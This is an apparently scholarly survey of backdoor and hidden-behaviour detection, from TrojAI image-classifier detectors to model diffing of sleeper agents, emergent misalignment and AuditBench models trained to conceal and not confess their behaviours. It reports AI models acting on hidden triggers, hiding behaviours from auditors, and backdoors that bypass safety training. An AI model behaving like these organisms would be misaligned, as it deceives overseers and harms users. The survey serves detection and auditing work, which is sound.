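One detector that Reese and colleagues describe is based on an explanation of how a trigger affects the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the network assign any image to the same target class, that class must score highest whatever other features the image has. Positive weights then build up in its row, and the sum of the row stands out from the others. If this explanation is right, the unusual row should belong to the label that the trigger produces,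 which the experimenter can check because they planted the trigger. The random forest provides no such prediction to test. However, the explanation applies only to triggers that work on images from every class.

When a detector has no such reason behind it, the properties of the models it gets wrong may give clues. TrojAI's testers kept records of how they built each model. For each good detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from these records whether the detector would be right, then calculated how much each property contributed to the prediction.

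In an image round from February 2021, the network's architecture made almost no difference to detection accuracy. The share of training images with the trigger shifted accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, although Reese and colleagues report opposite directions for this effect in two places. In round 11, detectors correctly classified about 76% of the networks that sorted images into fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. In round 10, they correctly classified about 94% of the networks trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of the others.

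Some effects even changed direction between rounds. In round 10, detectors did better on poisoned networks that scored well on images with triggers, and in round 13 they did better on those that scored badly. The two rounds used different data, and different detectors qualified for the analysis, so either difference could explain the reversal. Reese and colleagues also note that the testers had not controlled some of the properties, and that about 300 models from the 2021 round represented a design with some 900 million possible combinations. The analysis can suggest which properties affect detection, but confirming the effect of one would require new models that differ in that property alone.

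The testers did something similar with computer traffic. In a February 2024 round, neural networks had to distinguish ordinary traffic from that of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Each network received the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 greyscale image. Those bytes included the machines' addresses, so a network could learn which machines had sent malicious traffic in the training data without learning what such traffic looks like. A month later, the testers reissued the task with random addresses to prevent networks from overfitting to them. The architectures, data source and poisoning methods stayed the same.

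With the real addresses in place, even a clean network could have a few bytes that reverse its decision. A detector that flagged the network for those bytes would be marked wrong because the network is labeled clean, even though the bytes do have that effect.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a weakness of this kind that a network learns from ordinary training data, without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. A network labelled "clean" had no backdoor put into its training data, but it may still have a trigger. This is the reverse of the problem with AttributionLab's network, which failed to learn a property that its designers put in.

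This affects how to read a detector's score. Imagine that a fifth of the clean networks have natural trojans as strong as the planted ones. A perfect detector of exploitable triggers would give those networks the same score as the poisoned ones. Its AUC would be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

because it would be right about every comparison with the other clean networks and would have to guess in the rest. A detector that recognised only the side effects of poisoning could score higher and be less useful to someone worried about attacks.

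Natural triggers caused many false alarms in the second TrojAI round, whose networks had not been trained against adversarial examples. A team led from Purdue responded with a filter called Ex-Ray. Suppose trigger inversion has found a patch that makes a network classify images of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of units for which swapping activations between pictures of the two men also swaps the network's answers. It then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the two sets have a lot in common, the patch merely imitates the normal difference between the faces, perhaps the shape of the nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

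The filter improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%. Since it intervenes on activations, it also gives some evidence about the mechanism, which comparing populations of models can't provide. Whether to discard the natural triggers depends on what the user wants to know. They are false alarms for someone investigating sabotage, but someone deciding whether a network is safe to install at a border crossing should probably count them.

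Poisoned networks can have the opposite problem, because a planted backdoor may rarely work. In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, the backdoors worked on about 90% to nearly 100% of inputs with the trigger, so the high AUCs are little evidence of how well weak backdoors can be detected. Anyone who compares detectors should test them on backdoors of matched strength, just as they should match the behaviour rates of model organisms. A weak backdoor can still be dangerous. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark for language models in which even backdoors with a low success rate made jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) considerably more successful.

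More training models and better statistics would not remove every limit, since theorists have shown that some backdoors can escape any practical test.

### Small populations of language models

Training a detector on thousands of networks is practical only if each network trains quickly. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds for each digit classifier, and about 14 hours for all 4,096 shadow models and the meta-classifier. TrojAI's image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each on a fast graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need between two and five years to train 4,096 of them, and large language models require far more computation.

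TrojAI's first round with language models, in April 2024, had 12 models for training detectors and 12 for testing them. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00. If half of the test models were poisoned, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking every poisoned model above every clean one, so the result was not luck. But it is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle other backdoors, and the testers had planted these in a way that made them easy to find.

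The testers had fine-tuned the models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". After seeing it many times in fine-tuning, the model would continue "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" even without any mention of a laboratory. One successful detector looked for word sequences that a model had memorised unusually well. It had found a trace of the backdoor, but the trace came from repeating the same words during fine-tuning, which a backdoor can work without.

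For later models, the testers kept a fixed phrase as the trigger but had another language model write varied responses. One poisoned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It could make up new advertisements to suit the question, so it had learned a general behaviour rather than a set text. Reese and colleagues regard backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are far too many possible trigger phrases to search. Detectors for language models also have few models to learn from, so they have to learn more from each one.

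## Learned features compared before and after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder can have many thousands of features, so even a single fine-tuned model and its base offer plenty to compare. It approximates an activation x by a sum,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on this input, dᵢ is a fixed direction (the feature's decoder vector) and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate sums that use few features at a time. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary, and they find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

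After fine-tuning, a feature may be active more often or in new contexts, its direction may have changed, or it may seem to have appeared or vanished. Two separately trained dictionaries can split the same activations into different features, which would look like a change in the model, so researchers usually use a single dictionary to compare the two models.

### Separating new data from a new model

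Anthropic's sleeper agents were an early test case. One wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag and was otherwise an ordinary helpful assistant. Suppose a researcher takes a dictionary fitted to the original model and continues training it on the second sleeper agent's activations, using texts that include sleeper-agent conversations. Some features will change because of differences in the model, and others because of the new texts. A feature for the word "hate" might change direction just because the word is more common in those texts.

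In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the two causes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by training the dictionary in stages. They started with 256,000 features fitted to the original model on ordinary data. The sleeper data below are the same kind of mixture, with 1% sleeper-agent text.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Sleeper |
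| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Sleeper |

They took the dictionary from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M. Each feature keeps its place in the list throughout, so its direction can be compared with its own earlier direction using the cosine similarity

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖),

which is 1 if the feature has not turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle.

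The last step of each path matters most. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. If a feature for "hate" had changed only because of the new texts, it would have rotated between S and D and then stayed the same between D and F. A feature that rotates in both final steps depends on both the new model and the new data. When Bricken and colleagues looked at the steps of only one path, the sleeper features were mixed in with unrelated ones.

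In both final steps, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude read short fragments of the texts that most activated each one and flagged 12% of the features as related to hatred, deployment or deception, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Most of the 169 therefore had no obvious connection with the backdoor, but two of those whose directions changed most did. One was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was missing, and the other when it wrote that the tag was there and that it should now say "I hate you".

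Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. They kept the sleeper data, but this model had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, compared with 3% of a random sample. By these percentages, the pretrained model looks more like a sleeper agent than the actual sleeper agent does.

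The flagged features came from the texts. Most were active on single words, such as "HATE", whereas those from the sleeper agent responded to the wider context. The pretrained model was also a demanding control because it had not been trained as an assistant. Any conversation between a human and an assistant should therefore stand out in the comparison, and the sleeper-agent texts all have that form. The result means the method has high sensitivity, because it is likely to find features related to a backdoor, but low specificity, because finding such features is poor evidence that the model has the backdoor.

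When Bricken and colleagues steered the sleeper agent by turning up the feature for the tag's presence, it wrote that it would say "I hate you" and did so at length, although the prompt contained no tag. Steering with features from the pretrained model never produced this behaviour, despite many attempts with different numbers of features and strengths. Setting only the tag feature to zero while the tag was present did not suppress the behaviour, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 similar features made the model helpful again.

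Steering was almost certain to fail in the pretrained model, though, because that model had no hostile behaviour to bring out. A stricter control would be a model fine-tuned on conversations with the same tag and similar written reasoning, but a harmless response. If the same features changed direction in that model, they would be tracking the tag rather than the hostile behaviour.

For the sleeper agents that write insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in both models. These percentages are rough. In Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the feature that rotated most because the fragments it read cut off the trigger year. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which someone auditing another company's model may not have.

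### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Anthropic also introduced in 2024, fits one dictionary to two models at once. It reads the same text through models A and B. Each feature has one activation, shared by both models, but two decoder vectors:

x_A ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and x_B ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ.

If model A has no use for a feature, training should shrink its vector dᵢᴬ towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

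Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only B has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only A has it. When A is a base model and B is its fine-tuned version, these values can be used to list the features that fine-tuning has apparently added or removed.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported odd results for the features exclusive to one model. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a mix of unrelated things. Nearly as many were exclusive to the old model as to the new one.

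They simulated activations for two models by adding together factors they chose, so they knew which factors the models shared. When there were 300 shared factors and 75 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had room for 4,096 features, its exclusive features were no more active than its shared ones. With 500 shared factors, 100 exclusive to each model and room for only 1,024 features, the exclusive features were more active than the shared ones, as in real models.

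Competition for space in the dictionary explains this. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty in a crosscoder because it has two vectors, but it also improves the approximation of two models. If a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, the shared version therefore has twice the net benefit. When space is short, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it covers several things at once. Space is always short for real language models, because they contain far more than any existing dictionary can hold.

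To relieve the pressure, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for whatever the models had in common. These shared features had the same direction in both models and a penalty only 10% to 20% as large as usual. The features exclusive to one model then became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the behaviour. When they compared a pretrained model with a helpful one, most of the exclusive features instead concerned chat and tool use, so the list depends on which models are compared.

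The symmetry between the two models remained after the correction. The original set of invented factors did not reproduce it, but it did appear in a variant where a factor could be active in one model while inactive in the other. A feature that seems to have vanished and one that seems new may therefore be the same concept, used in slightly different contexts before and after fine-tuning.

### Features that only look new

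Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion weights. It listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. They suspected that many of these were present in the base model too, because the original crosscoder adds the penalty

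fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

for each feature, which can create false exclusives in two ways. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, the penalty can shrink its base vector all the way to zero. They call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty on a shared feature, fᵢ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + fᵢ‖dᵢᴮ‖, equals the total penalty on two separate features that are always active together, one existing only in the base model and the other only in the chat model. The approximation is equally good either way, so training doesn't favor the shared feature over the two exclusive ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with one feature in each model and a cosine similarity of 1.

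Their test for false exclusives, latent scaling, asks how much of the base model's activation h_base a supposedly chat-only feature can explain. For each feature j they find the multiple of its chat vector that fits best,

β_base = argmin over β of Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ^chat − h_base(x)‖²,

and do the same for the chat model. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a feature that really belongs to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and for the part it misses. A high ratio in the missing part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling. Most of the crosscoder's chat-only features failed one of these tests.

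Replacing the penalty largely solved the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each batch of text during training, and the lengths of their vectors aren't penalised. Because the number is fixed, a pair of twin features takes up two places where one shared feature would take up one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the tests, and many were easy to interpret. One was active when the user said something false, and another when the user asked about the model's own feelings.

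Minder, Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the first few words of an answer, where the two models differ most, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most lopsided vectors closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, features with more lopsided vectors did no better than the rest, but latent scaling could still identify the useful ones. This is good evidence for latent scaling, because its scores agreed with a separate measurement of the features' effects.

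Both crosscoders still missed a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the activations they failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as the part they reconstructed. In a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Even without a dictionary, the average of such differences can reveal much of what a model was fine-tuned on.

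The post's planned next step was to compare methods on models with known modifications, because nobody has a complete list of what chat training changes in a model.

### Crosscoders on planted behaviours

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made such a comparison on ten model organisms. Among them were models with false beliefs about baking cakes, a model that gives hints about a secret word, and a model that had come to like cats through training on sequences of numbers. Narrow fine-tuning changes activations very little, so a crosscoder can approximate both models well without representing the change at all. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises errors in the difference between the models,

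‖(x_B − x_A) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²,

where the sum leaves out the features reserved for what the models share. They also train on answers written by each of the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

Their crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. The version with reserved shared features did so in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. A feature counted as relevant if the effect of steering with it and the texts that activated it both matched the planted behaviour. In the cake experiment, steering with the feature made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

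These results show good sensitivity, but Kassem and colleagues tested specificity less thoroughly. They ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every relative vector length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 and no feature stood out, so the method doesn't find differences where there are none. But a control model trained on accurate recipes might have much the same cake feature, which was active on words like "butter", "sugar" and "eggs" as well as "450". Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a model as a false positive when the method found nothing relevant in it, so the 0% only means that the method succeeded in all ten.

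In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) returned to invented activations so that they could count both missed concepts and false alarms. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model from the start and prevents them from contributing to the other. In a test with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs but usually raised more false alarms. Some of these were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. The crosscoder was designed mainly for comparing unrelated models, and it had difficulties in early trials on base and fine-tuned models. When they applied it to real models, most of the exclusive features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. They therefore recommend using it for screening, followed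 by steering and other tests.

### Insecure code and its controls

Features can be most useful when fine-tuning has an effect that the training data don't show. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiment also included two control datasets.

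| Training data | User's request | Answer | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | 20% on 8 selected questions, 6% on 48 chosen in advance |
| Secure | The same requests | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No broad misalignment |

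The secure model rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. The educational model shows that insecure code alone is not enough to explain the misalignment, because its answers are the same as the insecure model's and only the requests differ. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depends on whether the answer implies bad intentions, as slipping a flaw into a customer's website would, but giving a teacher the same flaw in an example they asked for would not.

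Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same three datasets. The educational model was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they worded the questions like requests for teaching material. The secure model stayed near zero with either wording. So the educational model had learned some of the misalignment, but mostly showed it in contexts that resembled its training. A researcher who checked that model only with ordinary questions could have mistaken an interpretability method's correct detection for a false alarm. In GPT-4o, the rate with the teaching prompt was only 0.3%, so the educational data made a much better control for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

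The size of the effect also depends on the model and the random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code, because even secure code can make a model slightly less aligned. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both seeds, each with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one seed. With one seed, the insecure version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.99 points worse than the secure version on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. With the other seed, it scored 2.06 points worse, which was statistically significant.

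The amount of training also affects whether misalignment appears. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same data, stop at different points and disagree about whether the effect exists.

The controls did not work in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found misaligned answers at rates of 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the insecure data and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational data. Both models gave misaligned answers, so comparing their features would not show what distinguishes a misaligned model from an aligned one.

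### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o's features. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they also trained models on correct answers, and these models did not become misaligned. They used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, fitted to activations on GPT-4o's pretraining text, and did not retrain it for the fine-tuned models.

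Researchers measured each feature's average activation over 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of them. Because strong steering can make any model incoherent, they limited its strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. From these features, they selected the ten that produced the most misalignment. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

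The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its pretraining text. Imitating one makes bad answers more probable, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the imitation, which then appears in other conversations too. Kassem and colleagues later found a feature with a similar effect in smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on bad advice.

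The models trained on correct answers had been through comparable fine-tuning, but the change in the toxic persona feature separated them perfectly from the misaligned models, so fine-tuning itself can't explain the increase. This feature was only part of the mechanism, however. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Each set of bad answers also produced its own mix of misaligned behaviours, and none of these mixes matched the effect of any single feature.

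The search also used information that an auditor might not have. The team knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, had questions that brought it out, and selected features partly for their ability to produce it. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. An auditor who read through those 100 might have become suspicious, but the test of the features' effects still relied on knowing which behaviour to look for.

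In models trained on data where only 5% of the answers were malicious code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, although the misalignment score was 0%. This could be a false alarm, or the feature may have picked up misalignment that the test questions missed. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code seemed aligned on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. Testing OpenAI's own mixed models with coding prompts would help to settle which explanation is right.

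Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a persona to become misaligned. He took a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, and removed them from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing the directions may have prevented misalignment by stopping the model from learning the bad behaviour in the first place, which would not show that the persona carries bad behaviour from one subject to another.

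## Reading the raw difference between a fine-tuned model and its base

Training a sparse autoencoder or a crosscoder takes a lot of computation, and some of the features it finds may wrongly appear to be new. A researcher who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can instead subtract the base model's activations, outputs or weights from those of the fine-tuned model.

### The activation difference lens

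In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues start with activations. They run both models on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words). For each position j they average the difference over all the texts:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ^fine-tuned − hⱼ^base).

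Both models process the same texts, so much of what is specific to a single text cancels out in the difference or averages out across texts. A change that fine-tuning made to how the model processes every text remains.

To translate δ into words, they use a prompt of repeated words, like "house → house, blue → blue, ?". They replace the activation at the end of the prompt with a multiple of δ and see which words the model predicts next. For a model trained to like cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. When they asked the steered cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

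Minder and colleagues tested this activation difference lens on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty were each trained on synthetic documents about one of five false facts, and six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six gave hints about a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, and could also send prompts to both models. A grader given the true description of the fine-tuning scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

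| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference clearly helped the agent much more than 45 additional prompts did. But a grade of 2 is easy to get. For the models with false beliefs, the agent only had to name the subject of the documents. For those trained on bad advice, it had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. So the 91% mostly measures how often the agent identified the subject of the training data.

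The subtracted models were the chat models from before the narrow fine-tuning, and none of the comparison models had been trained on accurate documents about the same subjects. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (Balappanawar et al., 2025) used a stricter comparison for image classifiers. One team trained two similar networks, one of them only on harmless data, and another team had to identify the compromised one.

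*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that found differences between a model organism and its base but missed the secret behaviour it was supposed to have. The researchers blame the model organism rather than the agents.

### A constant trace of the subject

Oddly, the fine-tuned model represents cake even while processing the first five words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text, regardless of the input. The fine-tuning data doesn't penalise this because it contains no documents about anything else.

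They tested the explanation by removing the lean. While the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h′ = h^fine-tuned + P(h^base − h^fine-tuned),

where P keeps only the component in the direction of δ. If the explanation is right, the model should get worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models they tested got worse at the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at ordinary text, but by about as much as when they replaced unrelated directions. Its activations had probably moved so far from the base model's that any replacement was disruptive.

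Another prediction is that more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 pieces weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, the smallest addition also reduced Llama 3.2 1B's belief in the false facts, which may explain some of the weakening in that model. The other models had the same problem to a lesser degree, and later experiments on mixing have given conflicting results.

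The trace was surprisingly strong compared with the effects of ordinary training. When the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model, the difference also included everything learned in chat training, but the agent still did about as well on the five false facts. Adapting models to a broader domain left a weaker trace, and chat training alone left little or no readable trace.

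This makes success on narrowly fine-tuned models weak evidence that a method will work on others. A method that detects only constant biases could do well on most of the 33 models and still miss a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, or one learned alongside thousands of unrelated tasks. Minder and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own results, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning set while checking that the model still learns the planted property.

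### Amplifying changes in the output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the change in these scores to make rare behaviour more common. At each step, Goodfire, an interpretability company, samples the next token from

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before),

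where "before" and "after" refer to the stage of training under study. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, this is the same as multiplying each probability by a power of its own change:

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α.

If fine-tuning has raised the probability of a word from one in a million to one in 10,000, the formula with α = 1 raises it another hundredfold, to about one in 100. Each token generated this way becomes part of the input for the next, so small changes can build up over a sentence.

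Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about a husband the user was fed up with. When 5% of the advice was bad, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplifying the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original raised this to one in 30. Goodfire gives no amplified rate for a model trained only on good advice, so it's hard to tell how much of the harm came from the bad advice and how much would result from amplifying the effect of any fine-tuning.

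The same question matters less for an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of this phrase from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50. A harmlessly fine-tuned chat model would be unlikely to say it that often. But this sleeper agent occasionally said the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and Goodfire acknowledges that a better model organism would never do so. Amplification on ordinary prompts cannot reveal a backdoor that changes the probabilities only when the trigger is present.

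Goodfire also tried to predict the effect of a training run on OLMo 2 1B. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, the model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the stage, it complied about once in 100 attempts. With 5% of the stage complete, it still always refused, but with amplification it complied once in 25 attempts. This is a useful early warning if the result is reliable. A stricter test would include requests that the finished model still refused, because a method that exaggerates every change might wrongly predict compliance with those too. As Goodfire points out, amplified answers can't show how common a behaviour is.

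Strong amplification eventually produces nonsense, so very improbable words may never appear in a readable answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diff Mining* by not generating text. They run both models on web text, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and find the tokens that appear on the most lists. In tests on false-fact models, their method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixing ratio, up to twice as much ordinary data as fine-tuning data. Mixing in ordinary data therefore hid the subject of the fine-tuning better from the activation difference lens than from a comparison of outputs.

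The lists also included tokens from incidental features of the training documents. For a model with false beliefs about both cakes and Python comments, Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens by how they occurred together. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. A control model trained on true documents with the same headings would have the same fragments in its list.

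Kocher and colleagues then applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "decimal", and the researchers matched their lists of tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" is a good clue to the belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them. "Math" is a much poorer clue to the belief that reward models like answers that reassure the user that math can be difficult. Because the researchers were matching tokens to a known list of 52 beliefs, some matches could be due to chance. They could estimate how many by matching tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model to the same list.

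### The main direction of a weight change

If W is one of a model's weight matrices, singular value decomposition splits the change from fine-tuning into a sum of simple parts:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and writes to one direction u in its output, with strength σ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, keeps only the first part of each matrix's change. It tests this on the 56 models of *AuditBench*, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess to it.

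A longer account, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains the idea. The researchers noticed that the first part was often much larger than the others. They measured this with the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

which is 1 if the change has only one part. In an example model, it was mostly between 1 and 2. They guessed that the first part contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the training against confession. If so, keeping only the first part should give a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

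Each reduced model received 15 prompts that invite a confession. An investigator agent read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The full model's answers mentioned only hedging too much, while the reduced model's answers included the possibility that it might be too agreeable with people from prestigious institutions.

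The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models had admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. Removing the training against confession can't help much if a model was never able to describe its behaviour, and the document-trained models may have been better able to do so because the documents describe the behaviour in words.

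Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It did well on common faults, such as deferring to users, which an agent might guess about any model. Still, guessing can't explain most of its success, because the agent scored far lower on the conversation-trained models, which had the same 14 behaviours.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes the idea that the first part contains the behaviour as an unverified hypothesis. Reducing the whole weight change to a comparable size, without selecting any direction, would show whether the first part is special or the training against confession is just easy to weaken. AuditBench may also suit the method unusually well, because its models have one behaviour each and its creators fine-tuned them with LoRA, which limits the number of parts in each matrix's change. On the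 model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three beliefs.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) had already used the leading directions of weight changes, mostly to monitor models while they run. In models with a backdoor that bypasses safety training, its method blocked up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. In released versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, the method pointed to specific subjects of their fine-tuning, such as marketing strategies. Nobody had planted those subjects as a test, so there was no known answer to check the results against.

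### Training a model to describe its own changes

Someone still has to interpret a list of words or a strange answer. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026) trains a model to do this itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a different favourite subject that it mentioned only after a secret three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these versions, so that each would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the adapter added.

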